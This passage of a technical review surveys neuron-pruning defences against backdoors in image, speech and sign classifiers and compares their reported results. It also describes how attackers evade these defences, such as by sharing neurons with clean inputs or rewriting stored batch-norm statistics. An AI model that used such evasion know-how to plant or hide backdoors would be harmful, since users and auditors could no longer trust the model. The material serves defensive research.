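The researchers tested the rule on three backdoored networks. A face recogniser covering 1,283 people identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a chosen person. A speech recogniser classified each spoken digit as the next one up when the recording contained a certain noise pattern. A sign detector mislabelled any sign with a Post-it note on it, with no particular wrong label as the target.

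In all three cases, attack success dropped sharply only after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. A real defender cannot measure that drop without the trigger, and so has to use the accuracy limit to decide when to stop pruning. With a limit of four percentage points, attack success fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs.

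The sign figure can include errors that the backdoor didn't cause, because any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker. Liu and colleagues computed it as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered images to accuracy on clean ones. A detector that Gu and colleagues had trained without a backdoor scored 82.0% on signs with the yellow square and 90.0% on clean signs, which gives an attack success rate of about 9% by the same formula. The backdoor therefore probably still caused most of the remaining 35%.

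### When clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons

An accuracy limit protects every neuron that clean inputs depend on, including any that also carry the backdoor. Liu and colleagues demonstrated the problem themselves by training backdoored networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant for both kinds of input. In the speech and sign networks, only 3% to 15% of the neurons in that layer were active.

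Before any defence was applied, these networks were nearly as accurate on clean inputs as the ordinary backdoored ones for faces (97.4% against 97.8%) and speech (98.8% against 99.0%). The difference was larger for signs (82.0% against 84.9%).

Pruning failed on all three:

- **Faces:** clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the attack stopped working.
- **Speech:** cutting attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor.
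- **Signs:** clean accuracy fell while attack success remained high.

A backdoor can therefore use neurons that clean inputs also activate. Liu and colleagues point out that a trigger can make a neuron fire more strongly than clean inputs do, as with neuron B in network two of the three-neuron example, or suppress neurons that clean inputs activate. Ranking neurons by their average activation on clean inputs would miss both effects.

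The attacker in this experiment controlled all of training, so the experiment does not show how often poisoned data alone leads to the same arrangement. It may have done so in the spiking networks where Riaño and colleagues planted clean-label backdoors, since those backdoors largely survived pruning with the same four-point limit.

### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights, usually in small steps, and here it uses only clean examples. It takes much less computing time than training from scratch, which could take days for a large image network. When fine-tuned, Liu and colleagues' networks converged within minutes.

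On its own, fine-tuning should miss dormant neurons. Let zₖ be neuron k's weighted sum of its inputs xᵢ before the ReLU, and wⱼₖ its weight into neuron j. If L is the loss on a clean example, the gradients for its incoming and outgoing weights are

∂L/∂wₖᵢ = (∂L/∂aₖ) · ReLU′(zₖ) · xᵢ

∂L/∂wⱼₖ = (∂L/∂zⱼ) · aₖ

When zₖ is negative, ReLU′(zₖ) and aₖ are both zero, so both gradients are zero. If that happens on every clean example, fine-tuning leaves the neuron's weights as the attacker set them, apart from any weight decay.

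A neuron that clean inputs activate receives gradients, so fine-tuning can change it. But fine-tuning uses no triggered examples, so it adjusts the neuron to improve clean classification and breaks the backdoor only as a side effect. The changes will also be small if the network already classifies the clean examples confidently, because ∂L/∂aₖ is then close to zero.

Fine-pruning first removes backdoor neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the network, which repairs the accuracy lost to pruning and alters the remaining neurons. The table gives attack success rates for the ordinary backdoors and for those that use neurons that are also active on clean inputs.

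| Network and backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, shared neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, shared neurons | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Signs, shared neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. On the ordinary sign detector, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.3%.

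The sign results fit the explanation well. Fine-tuning hardly affected the ordinary backdoor but more than halved the success of the one that shared neurons. The other results fit less well. Fine-tuning completely removed the ordinary face backdoor, even though its neurons were dormant on clean inputs. On speech, fine-tuning left more of the neuron-sharing backdoor than of the ordinary one.

One possible reason is that a neuron with a low average activation can still be active on some clean examples, and gradients would reach it on those examples. Fine-tuning also changes other layers, which may stop the trigger from activating a dormant neuron even if the neuron's own weights never change.

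It is also surprising that fine-pruning eliminated the shared speech backdoor when fine-tuning alone left it at 52%, because pruning should have first removed neurons that neither clean nor backdoored inputs used. Pruning may have continued far enough to damage clean classification, which would have given fine-tuning larger errors to correct and so changed the shared neurons more.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, found clean fine-tuning much less effective. They backdoored four networks by the *BadNets* method, and after one pass of fine-tuning over a clean sample, the attacks still succeeded 93% to 96% of the time. One of the four was a face recogniser with the same design and image collection as the network that Liu and colleagues had completely cleared of its backdoor. The length of fine-tuning may explain part of the difference, because Liu and colleagues trained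 until the network converged. The two studies also used different triggers.

Liu and colleagues also treated the choice of defence as a game in which the defender's payoff is clean accuracy minus attack success rate. For speech, the payoffs were:

| Defence | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor with shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

Fine-pruning is the better choice whichever backdoor the attacker plants. The same calculation for signs gives payoffs against the two attacks of 0.585 and 0.508 for fine-pruning, and −0.064 and 0.453 for fine-tuning. For faces, all four payoffs are about 0.98, so pruning adds nothing. The game covers only these two attacks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a backdoor designed to survive fine-pruning.

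### Pruning by response to a reconstructed trigger

A neuron's average activation on clean inputs contains no direct information about the trigger. Wang and colleagues therefore reconstruct a trigger first and then look for the neurons that respond to it. For each class t, they search for the smallest change to an image that makes the network assign it to t. The change consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m, whose values between 0 and 1 determine how far the pattern replaces each pixel of image x:

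x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The search minimises the following quantity over a set of clean images, where f is the network and |m| is the sum of the mask's values:

loss(f(x′), t) + λ|m|

The first term rewards changes that produce the label t, and the second penalises large masks. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images receive the label. A backdoor provides a shortcut to its target class, so that class should need an unusually small mask. Wang and colleagues therefore flag any class whose mask is far smaller than the typical mask for the other classes.

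They then give each neuron a score equal to its average activation on images with the reconstructed trigger minus its average on clean images. They prune the highest-scoring neurons first and stop when the reconstructed trigger no longer works.

Unlike pruning dormant neurons, this method can find a backdoor neuron that is also active on clean inputs, and it gives the defender a way to estimate when the backdoor is gone. But it doesn't make a shared neuron safer to delete. In network two, neuron B has the highest score, but it is also needed to classify clean inputs from the target class correctly.

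Wang and colleagues first pruned the second-to-last layer. In a classifier of German traffic signs, removing 30% of that layer's neurons cut attack success to nearly zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 points. The attack had worked with only the top 1% of the layer's neurons active, but those neurons were not necessary for it, because lower-ranked neurons could also carry the backdoor.

In the face recogniser, where this layer has only 160 neurons, reducing attack success to 1.6% cut clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. The researchers concluded that neurons for the trigger and for clean inputs were heavily mixed there. When they pruned the last convolutional layer instead, attack success fell below 1% in all four *BadNets* models, while accuracy dropped by less than 0.8 points and at most 8% of the neurons were removed. This fits the evidence that the trigger and the target class merge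 late in a network, so the same backdoor can be easy or hard to prune depending on the layer.

The method also depends on how closely the reconstructed trigger matches the real one. Wang and colleagues tested it on two face recognisers whose attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular internal neurons. For one of them, the search produced a trigger that was much smaller than the real one and in a different part of the image. Pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the repair had worked.

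Pruning worked less well on this network than retraining on images that carried the reconstructed trigger and their correct labels, which reduced the real trigger's success rate to 3.7%. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced it to 10.9%, though it had failed on the *BadNets* models. Wang and colleagues suggest that a backdoor is easier to disrupt by retraining when it is concentrated in a few specially tuned neurons.

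The search also assumes that the trigger is small. On the 32 × 32 pixel images of German signs, the target class no longer stood out once the trigger grew beyond 14 × 14. Attackers who anticipate the defence can mislead scores based on activation differences. Only about 58% of the 183 defences reviewed in *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) consider an attacker who adapts to them.

### Fine-pruning in recent tests

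Fine-Pruning is still the third most common baseline in the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, but newer tests cast doubt on how much of its effect comes from pruning. *BackdoorBench* (2024) tested it against attacks that poisoned between 0.1% and 10% of the training data. As that share grew, the attack success rate after fine-pruning first rose and then fell sharply, and plain fine-tuning produced a similar pattern.

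To find out why, the benchmark's researchers examined fine-tuning on one attack. With 5% poisoning, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, and its activations changed little. With 10% poisoning, it classified only 92% correctly, and its activations changed much more. Fine-tuning has more to correct when the backdoored network fits clean data less well, as the gradient formulas suggest.

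In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) varied the amount of pruning and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They used 14 separately trained image classifiers with a *BadNets* trigger and counted a backdoor as removed when attack success fell to 5% or less.

| Defence | Backdoors removed | Average remaining ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 0 of 14 | 85.6% |
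| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 1 of 14 | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 14 of 14 | 1.8% |
| Fine-pruning, 20% of neurons | 10 of 14 | 6.2% |
| Fine-pruning, 30% of neurons | 14 of 14 | 1.6% |
| Fine-pruning, 40% of neurons | 14 of 14 | 1.4% |

Pruning 30% of the neurons removed every backdoor, but so did fine-tuning in larger steps without any pruning. Comparing fine-pruning only with fine-tuning in smaller steps would therefore overstate the value of pruning.

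The choice of attack matters more. In separate tests with BackdoorBench's software, fine-pruning removed the *BadNets* backdoor from all 11 networks that Xu and colleagues trained. They then tried fine-pruning, fine-tuning and NAD (a variant of fine-tuning in which a second copy of the network guides the first) on four attacks whose triggers spread over the whole image. The three methods together succeeded in one of 69 attempts.

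A spread-out trigger alone doesn't explain these failures. WaNet also warps the whole image, yet the same three methods removed its backdoor in 21 of 24 attempts. The way the attacker trains the network matters too. When Xu and colleagues trained the BadNets models with a constant learning rate, instead of lowering it gradually as usual, the three methods together removed the backdoor in only 15 of 33 attempts, down from all 33. They did not identify which neurons carried the surviving backdoors, so these results cannot separate the effect of shared neurons from other causes.

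Fine-pruning also works poorly against backdoors that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched ordinary networks for triggers that already worked, then fine-pruned the networks while keeping the loss of clean accuracy below 2%. One type of trigger remained just as effective, and another became only slightly weaker. This would be expected if such triggers exploit neurons that the network uses for normal classification.

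Even a successful repair can harm clean accuracy more than it appears to. For each backdoored network, Xu and colleagues trained a twin with the same recipe but at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a backdoor, and applied the same defence to both. Fine-pruning lowered the clean accuracy of the *BadNets* twins by 1.05 points. Their figures imply that it raised the accuracy of the backdoored networks by about 0.2 points, which would make the defence look harmless. The backdoored networks started about two points below their twins, so fine-tuning could recover some of that lost accuracy.

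The loss in accuracy also depends on how much clean data the defender has. On networks without a backdoor, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the clean set was 1% as large as the training set, or 500 images, and by 0.28 points when it was as large as the full training set. Someone who downloads a network and has only a few hundred clean images should therefore expect a loss near 3.79 points.

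## Finding backdoor neurons from activation statistics and weights

Fine-Pruning scores each neuron by its average activation on clean inputs, so it misses a backdoor neuron that clean inputs also activate. Later defences still score every neuron and prune the most extreme ones, but they replace the average with another measurement. Some use the neuron's highest activation or the shape of its activation distribution, while others need only its weights.

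### Maximum activation

In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Xu, Liu and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to mislabel German traffic signs that carried a small square. Adding the square raised the highest activation in the last convolutional layer more clearly than it raised measures that combine all the activations.

Their defence therefore prunes the neurons in that layer that a trigger activates above a threshold. The defender does not know the trigger, so the researchers reconstructed one with the search from Neural Cleanse. The threshold starts at 32.3, the highest activation on clean images, and the defender lowers it as long as accuracy on clean images stays high.

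At a threshold of 7, attack success fell only from 81.61% to 48.42%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.91% to 95.21%. Reducing the threshold to 6 lowered attack success by another 5.4 points, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points. Many of the neurons removed in that step were evidently useful for classifying clean signs.

A high peak is an unreliable sign of a backdoor neuron when neurons are shared. In network two of the three-neuron example, this rule would prune neuron B first, although the target class needs it.

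### Why a backdoor neuron's values form two humps

A neuron's pre-activation is its value before the ReLU. In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) compared pre-activations on clean and triggered images, taking the highest value in each channel's grid. In an ordinary neuron, the two distributions were nearly identical and roughly bell-shaped. In a typical backdoor neuron, the values from triggered images formed a second bell curve some distance from the one for clean images.

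If a share ρ of the training images carries the trigger, the neuron's values on the whole training set follow the mixture

(1 − ρ) · N(μ, σ²) + ρ · N(μ̂, σ̂²)

where N(μ, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the symbols with hats describe the triggered images. The defence assumes that μ and μ̂ are far apart in backdoor neurons and almost equal in all others.

Entropy-based pruning detects the mixture by its differential entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a value is:

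h = −∫ p(z) ln p(z) dz

Here p is the distribution of the neuron's values after standardisation, which shifts and rescales them to have mean 0 and variance 1. Among all distributions with a given variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy. If a distribution has two humps, much of the variance comes from the distance between them, so each hump must be narrow for the total variance to equal 1. This makes the values easier to predict, so the entropy is lower.

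The defender computes h for every neuron in a layer and prunes those for which

h < (layer mean of h) − u · (layer standard deviation of h)

Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The method needs the poisoned training set, because clean images alone would not produce the second hump. So it suits someone who trained a network on untrusted data but not someone who downloaded only the finished network.

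### Stored statistics as a substitute for poisoned data

A downloaded network often contains statistics about its training data, because many convolutional networks use batch normalisation. This subtracts a channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the network stores running averages of each channel's mean and variance, which it uses after training. If some training images carried a trigger, the stored values describe the mixture of clean and triggered images.

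Let d be the distance between the two humps, and suppose that both have variance σ². The stored mean μ̃ and variance σ̃² are then

μ̃ = μ + ρd

σ̃² = σ² + ρ(1 − ρ)d²

The defender measures μ and σ² on a small set of clean images and compares them with the stored values. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For two normal distributions it is

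D = ln(σ̃/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ̃)²] / (2σ̃²) − ½

D is zero when the statistics match. The defender prunes neurons whose D is more than u standard deviations above the layer's mean, with the same values of u as before.

The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images poisoned. The statistics-based method used 500 clean images. Zheng and colleagues ran maximum-activation pruning for comparison. The blended attack overlays a faint second image, and the reflection attack's trigger looks like a natural reflection.

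| Attack | No defence | Entropy | Stored statistics | Maximum activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets*, one target class | 100.0% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 100.0% |
| *BadNets*, each class relabelled as the next | 93.9% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Clean-label (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry) | 98.8% | 0.9% | 7.0% | 98.8% |
| WaNet | 99.7% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 99.7% |
| Blended | 99.6% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Reflection | 98.4% | 8.9% | 6.5% | 98.5% |
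| IAD | 97.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 88.5% |

Neither of the new methods lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.9 points, though a drop of that size could still mean a loss of 9 points in the target class alone. On Tiny ImageNet, both methods reduced the success rate of every attack to below 2% except the reflection attack, which still succeeded 17.1% of the time after entropy-based pruning and 23.8% after the statistics-based method.

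The stored-statistics method removed the *BadNets*, clean-label and blended backdoors with just ten clean images. It needed more for the reflection attack, possibly because that attack's two humps are closer together and harder to distinguish.

Both methods weaken when the attacker poisons fewer images, since the second hump shrinks. With 1% poisoning, the reflection attack still succeeded 24.1% of the time after entropy-based pruning and 21.2% after the statistics-based method. With 5% poisoning, the clean-label attack kept success rates of 15.9% and 12.1%. (At 1%, that attack never worked in the first place.)

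An attacker who supplies the finished network can also remove the evidence by replacing the stored means and variances with values measured on clean images, then adjusting the learned scale and shift to compensate. The backdoor remains and the network's outputs are exactly the same, but the stored statistics now match clean data. This change does not affect entropy-based pruning. Entropy-based pruning does less well against an attack that trains the network to give clean and triggered images similar internal activations. That attack kept a success rate of 24.7% after entropy-based pruning and 37.4% after the statistics-based method.

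### When the target class fills the upper hump

Both methods assume that a neuron's activations on clean images have a distribution with a single peak. A neuron that recognises one class may break this assumption, because its activation is high on that class and low on the others. The consequences follow from the formulas, but no experiment here tests them directly.

In a hypothetical example with ten equally common classes, an attacker adds the trigger to images drawn evenly from all of them. Each neuron's values cluster around 6 on the images it responds to and around 0 on all others, with a standard deviation of 1 in each cluster. The table compares three such neurons. The entropy shortfall is how far a neuron's entropy is below that of a normal distribution, and D is the gap between stored and clean statistics.

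| Neuron responds to | Shortfall, 10% poisoned | D, 10% poisoned | Shortfall, 1% poisoned | D, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger only | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.022 |
| The target class only | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Either | 0.46 | 0.063 | 0.41 | 0.001 |

The shared neuron still has two humps, and its entropy is the lowest of the three. But a harmless class neuron also has two humps. At 10% poisoning, the class neuron's entropy equals that of the pure trigger neuron, and at 1% the class neuron looks far more suspicious. Entropy therefore shows that a neuron separates the images into two groups, but not whether the trigger defines them.

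Stored statistics avoid that mistake because the class neuron has the same statistics during training as on clean images, so D is zero. They are less effective at detecting the shared neuron, whose upper hump already contains the target class. Triggered images only enlarge that hump, and D is about a sixth of its value for the pure trigger neuron at 10% poisoning and about a twentieth at 1%.

Clean-label poisoning could remove even this signal. If the attacker puts the trigger only on target-class images whose activations would have been in the upper hump anyway, the stored statistics do not change. Riaño and colleagues believe that clean-label triggers use neurons of this kind. The signal would return if the trigger pushed the neuron's activation higher than the class alone does.

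The number of neurons each method must prune gives some indirect evidence. To bring attack success below 10%, entropy-based pruning had to remove 2 neurons for the one-target *BadNets* attack and 19 for the clean-label attack, while the statistics-based method had to remove 3 and 71 respectively. The neurons that mattered for the clean-label backdoor evidently stood out less, as the example predicts. Yet pruning those 71 neurons lowered clean accuracy by only 0.9 points, so most of them cannot have been essential for recognising clean images.

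It is unclear how often class neurons cause false alarms. In plots of a few layers, both scores picked out the neurons whose removal most weakened the backdoor, along with some that had little to do with it. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) object that the mismatch in stored statistics was illustrated for only one filter, which is little evidence that filters in every layer separate cleanly. The relative cut-off may prevent some false alarms. If a layer contains many class neurons, their low entropy lowers the mean and widens the spread, so none of them is an outlier. This would not keep a lone class neuron in an early layer from being flagged.

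### Channel Lipschitz Pruning

*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses no images. A small trigger has to cause a large change inside the network, so some channels must amplify it strongly. The method estimates from the weights how strongly each channel can amplify a change in the input.

The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest number L for which

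‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. If L is 5, a change of size 2 in the input can change the output by at most 10. The bound for a channel takes three steps:

1. A layer with weight matrix W turns a change z into Wz. The largest possible ratio of ‖Wz‖ to ‖z‖ is the matrix's largest singular value, written σ(W).
2. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so its constant is 1.
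3. When functions follow one another, their constants multiply to give an upper bound for the whole chain.

For channel k in layer l, with incoming weights wₖ, this gives

L(channel k) ≤ ‖wₖ‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(Wₗ₋₁)

All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so the defender can rank them by the first factor alone. For a convolutional channel, the researchers arrange the filter's weights as a matrix with one row per input channel and use its largest singular value sₖ, which approximates the true constant. They count any batch normalisation as part of the weights. The rule is to prune channel k if

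sₖ > (layer mean of s) + u · (layer standard deviation of s)

with u set to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet.

To check whether the score is related to backdoors, Zheng and colleagues measured how much a *BadNets* trigger changed each channel's output. The channels that changed most tended to have unusually high scores. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, pruning reduced average attack success from 98.7% to 2.8% and clean accuracy by 0.7 points. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced average attack success from 97.5% to 1.9% and accuracy by one point. The whole procedure took 2.9 seconds on an ordinary processor.

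A cut-off u between 3 and 4 worked on most of the network designs tested, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. The range of safe values was narrowest for the clean-label attack, possibly because its channels score lower than those in other attacks. At 1% poisoning, this attack still succeeded about 10% of the time after pruning. A defender with no images cannot tune u, because they cannot measure even the loss of clean accuracy.

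### Does high sensitivity single out the backdoor?

The bound reflects the input change that the neuron amplifies most, which may have nothing to do with the trigger. A neuron with weights (3, 4) has a Lipschitz constant of 5. A change of size 1 along (0.6, 0.8) changes its output by 5, but a change along (0.8, −0.6) has no effect. A high score therefore shows that the neuron strongly amplifies some input direction, but not which one. *BAN* (2024) adds that the method uses an upper bound for each channel and largely leaves unexamined how these bounds relate to the whole network's Lipschitz constant.

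Suppose a shared neuron's first weight is for a feature of the target class and its second is for the trigger. The neuron's score is 5, but it would be 3 with only the class weight and 4 with only the trigger weight. Sharing therefore makes the neuron easier to find by this score, although it makes it harder to find from stored statistics. However, pruning the neuron removes the class feature as well as the trigger.

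If earlier layers have already turned the trigger into evidence for the target class, however, the neuron needs only the class weight. Its score is then 3, the same as any other class neuron's, so the score does not reveal the backdoor. This is an inference from the formula, but measurements of real networks support parts of it.

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, computed the highest channel score in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. A clean network scored 6.09. Most of the backdoored networks scored between 5.6 and 10.7, and one with a blended trigger that worked 95% of the time scored 5.76, less than the clean network. These results show that ordinary training also produces highly sensitive channels. They do not determine what Channel Lipschitz Pruning would prune, because it compares channels within a layer.

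DFBA, which writes a backdoor into one channel per layer, had the highest score, 17.8. Grond, a clean-label attack also designed to leave little trace in the weights, had the lowest, 3.6, and still succeeded 93% of the time.

Tajalli and colleagues stress that a channel with a high score may not respond to the trigger, and that one that does respond may have little influence on the output. They therefore multiply each channel's score by the ratio of its trigger response in the backdoored network to that in a clean one. With their higher poisoning rates on CIFAR-10, the average for the last convolutional layer was 1.9 and 2.2 for two clean-label attacks, and 3.3 to 21.0 for the other poisoning attacks. A clean-label trigger would produce low values if it worked largely through channels that already respond to it in a clean network. The measure requires the trigger and a clean reference network,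 so a defender cannot use it.

Dunnett and colleagues make the related objection that most filters in the original plots respond to the trigger at least a little and do not form two distinct clusters. Any cut-off then falls within a continuous range, so pruning may be the wrong tool.

The clearest failures come from tests of Channel Lipschitz Pruning by Li, Jiang and Yi on ten attacks. The method reduced the success rates of seven attacks to between 1.3% and 10.4%. The other three, FC, DFST and LIRA, still succeeded 59% to 66% of the time, while clean accuracy fell by 8 to 13 points. In those three networks, the method removed channels needed to classify clean images, so some unusually sensitive channels must be useful. The tests did not establish whether accuracy fell most for the target class.

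Researchers still use the method as a baseline. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies it to the adapters of models that process images and text. *BadSNN* (2026) finds it ineffective against most attacks on spiking networks, and argues that pruning fails against the paper's own attack because backdoor and clean neurons are entangled.

### Magnitude-based pruning

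Large weights are less suspicious if clean inputs depend on them, so magnitude-based pruning compares the size of a filter's weights with its usefulness on clean images. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks weights that do not help reduce the loss. In a clean network, deleting a larger filter should therefore tend to increase the clean loss more. A backdoor filter has extra weights for the trigger. In the earlier example, the weights (3, 4) have a total size of 5, but only the 3 is useful on clean images.

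Li, Jiang and Yi found that most backdoor filters were larger than clean filters with the same change in clean loss. Their method learns two multipliers, called masks, for each filter from 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, rather than using this size gap directly as a score. Here ‖wₖ‖ is the size of filter k, and λ and μ are small constants.

1. **Suppress the clean task.** Change the weights θ to maximise (clean loss) − μ‖θ‖². The network forgets how to classify clean images, and the weights that served this purpose shrink faster than the backdoor's.
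2. **Penalise size.** In the suppressed network, choose a mask mₖ between 0 and 1 for each filter to minimise (clean loss) + λ · Σ mₖ‖wₖ‖. A large filter keeps a high mask only if it helps with clean images.
3. **Protect useful filters.** In the original network, choose a second mask m′ₖ between 1 and 2 to minimise (clean loss) − λ · Σ m′ₖ‖wₖ‖. The masks of filters that are critical for clean accuracy rise, while those of backdoor and redundant filters hardly change.
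4. **Prune.** Add the two masks and remove the filters with the lowest sums. The researchers set the cut-off so that each network lost 30 filters.

Against the same ten attacks, this reduced average attack success to 4.0%, compared with 21.4% for Channel Lipschitz Pruning. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points. DFST remained the most successful attack at 20.4%, followed by LIRA at 9.7%.

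The third step explicitly addresses shared neurons by moving filters that matter to both tasks down the pruning order, behind filters that serve only the backdoor. This works in network one of the three-neuron example, where pruning C is enough. In network two, it would presumably protect B, which would preserve both the target class and the backdoor.

The method's logic implies two further problems, which the experiments do not isolate. Clean loss change is averaged over all classes, so a filter that only the target class needs can look too large for its usefulness, as a backdoor filter does. Conversely, if a neuron responds to the trigger as ordinary evidence for the target class, it has no extra weights, and its size matches its usefulness.

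Li, Jiang and Yi report that the link between size and usefulness is less obvious in networks with weak weight decay or unfinished training, which is why they added the suppression step.

Their method also struggles when few images are poisoned. With 250 poisoned images out of 50,000, it reduced the success rate of a one-target *BadNets* attack from 99.1% to 10.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 85.8%. When the attack instead relabelled each class as the next, its success rate fell only from 63.5% to 44.4%. The researchers attribute this to backdoor neurons blending in with clean ones at low poisoning rates. That could mean that the backdoor and the clean task share neurons, or that a few hundred images produce separate trigger neurons that differ too little from clean ones to stand out.

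## Learning which neurons to remove

Activation averages, entropy and weight size are fixed scores, so each relies on a guess about what backdoor neurons look like. A defender can instead specify how the repaired network should behave and use an optimiser to choose which neurons to prune. Magnitude-based pruning does part of this when it learns its masks. Four other defences do this more fully, and they differ mainly in how they expose the backdoor without the trigger.

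### Perturbing neurons until the backdoor appears

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found that clean images can be enough to provoke backdoor behaviour if the defender makes small changes to the network's weights. For neuron k with incoming weights wₖ, bias bₖ and inputs h, the perturbed activation is

aₖ = φ((1 + δₖ) wₖ·h + (1 + ξₖ) bₖ)

Each neuron has only two perturbation values. δₖ rescales all its incoming weights by the same factor, and ξₖ rescales its bias. The search looks for the values that do the most damage on clean images:

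maximise (clean loss of the perturbed network), with every δₖ and ξₖ between −ε and ε

Wu and Wang ran this search on three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10: one clean, one with a *BadNets* backdoor and one with an IAD backdoor. At every budget ε, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one. They misclassified most of these images as the target class, although none of the images contained a trigger. The clean network's errors were mostly predictions of other classes.

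Class imbalance could be a simpler explanation for this bias, because dirty-label poisoning had relabelled images into the target class, giving it 7,250 training images compared with 4,750 for each of the others. Wu and Wang therefore trained another clean network on equally unbalanced data, and its error rate was almost the same as the original clean network's. A network with the clean-label SIG backdoor, which leaves class sizes unchanged, was also more sensitive than a clean one.

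Their explanation is that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images and the perturbation activates them. The perturbation has the most effect when a neuron's weighted input and bias nearly cancel. If the weighted input is 5 and the bias is −5.2, the neuron outputs zero. With ε = 0.4, the perturbation can raise the input to 7 and change the bias to −3.12, which gives an output of 3.88. If both values are 0.1 instead, the same ε raises the output only from 0.2 to 0.28. Perturbing earlier layers at the same time can strengthen the effect by changing the neuron's inputs.

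### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang's defence learns a mask mₖ for each neuron, so that the network stays accurate on clean images even under the worst perturbation. It minimises

α · (clean loss with weights mₖwₖ) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of (clean loss with weights (mₖ + δₖ)wₖ and biases (1 + ξₖ)bₖ)

The trade-off coefficient α is between 0 and 1. Higher values give more weight to ordinary accuracy and less to resisting perturbation. Wu and Wang used α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4.

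Pruning is a yes-or-no choice for each neuron, and ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons by their count, far too many to try every combination. The method therefore lets the masks take any value between 0 and 1 during training and makes the final choice afterwards:

1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Draw random perturbations within the budget, move each by one step of size ε in the direction that increases the clean loss, and clip it to the budget.
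3. Adjust the masks by gradient descent to reduce the objective, and clip them to between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 2,000 rounds on batches of clean images.
5. Prune every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and restore the others to full strength.

A pruned neuron loses its incoming weights but keeps its bias. In networks with batch normalisation, the method perturbs and masks the learned scale and shift instead, because normalisation can cancel changes to the weights and bias.

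The main test used 500 clean images, ResNet-18 and six attacks on CIFAR-10, with five runs for each attack:

| Attack | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 93.7% | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.5% |
| Blended | 94.8% | 93.4% | 100.0% | 0.5% |
| IAD, one target class | 93.9% | 92.6% | 98.5% | 0.9% |
| IAD, each class relabelled as the next | 94.1% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 0.9% |
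| Clean-label (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry) | 93.8% | 92.7% | 99.9% | 4.0% |
| SIG | 93.6% | 93.4% | 94.3% | 0.3% |

On average, attack success fell by 96.44 points and clean accuracy by 1.47. With the same images, fine-pruning reduced attack success by 76.33 points and accuracy by 2.00. Fine-tuning in large steps reduced attack success by 94.55 points but lowered accuracy by 7.04.

The method can work with very little data because it learns only one or two values per neuron instead of adjusting 11 million weights. With 50 clean images, no attack succeeded more than 5.7% of the time on average, although clean accuracy fell by about 6.5 points. With 5,000 images, it fell by only about 0.5 points.

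Wu and Wang also tested whether the perturbations were necessary. When they set α to 1, which removes the perturbation term, no mask value came close to zero. Pruning the 5% of neurons with the lowest mask values still disabled the backdoor, but clean accuracy dropped sharply when they pruned more.

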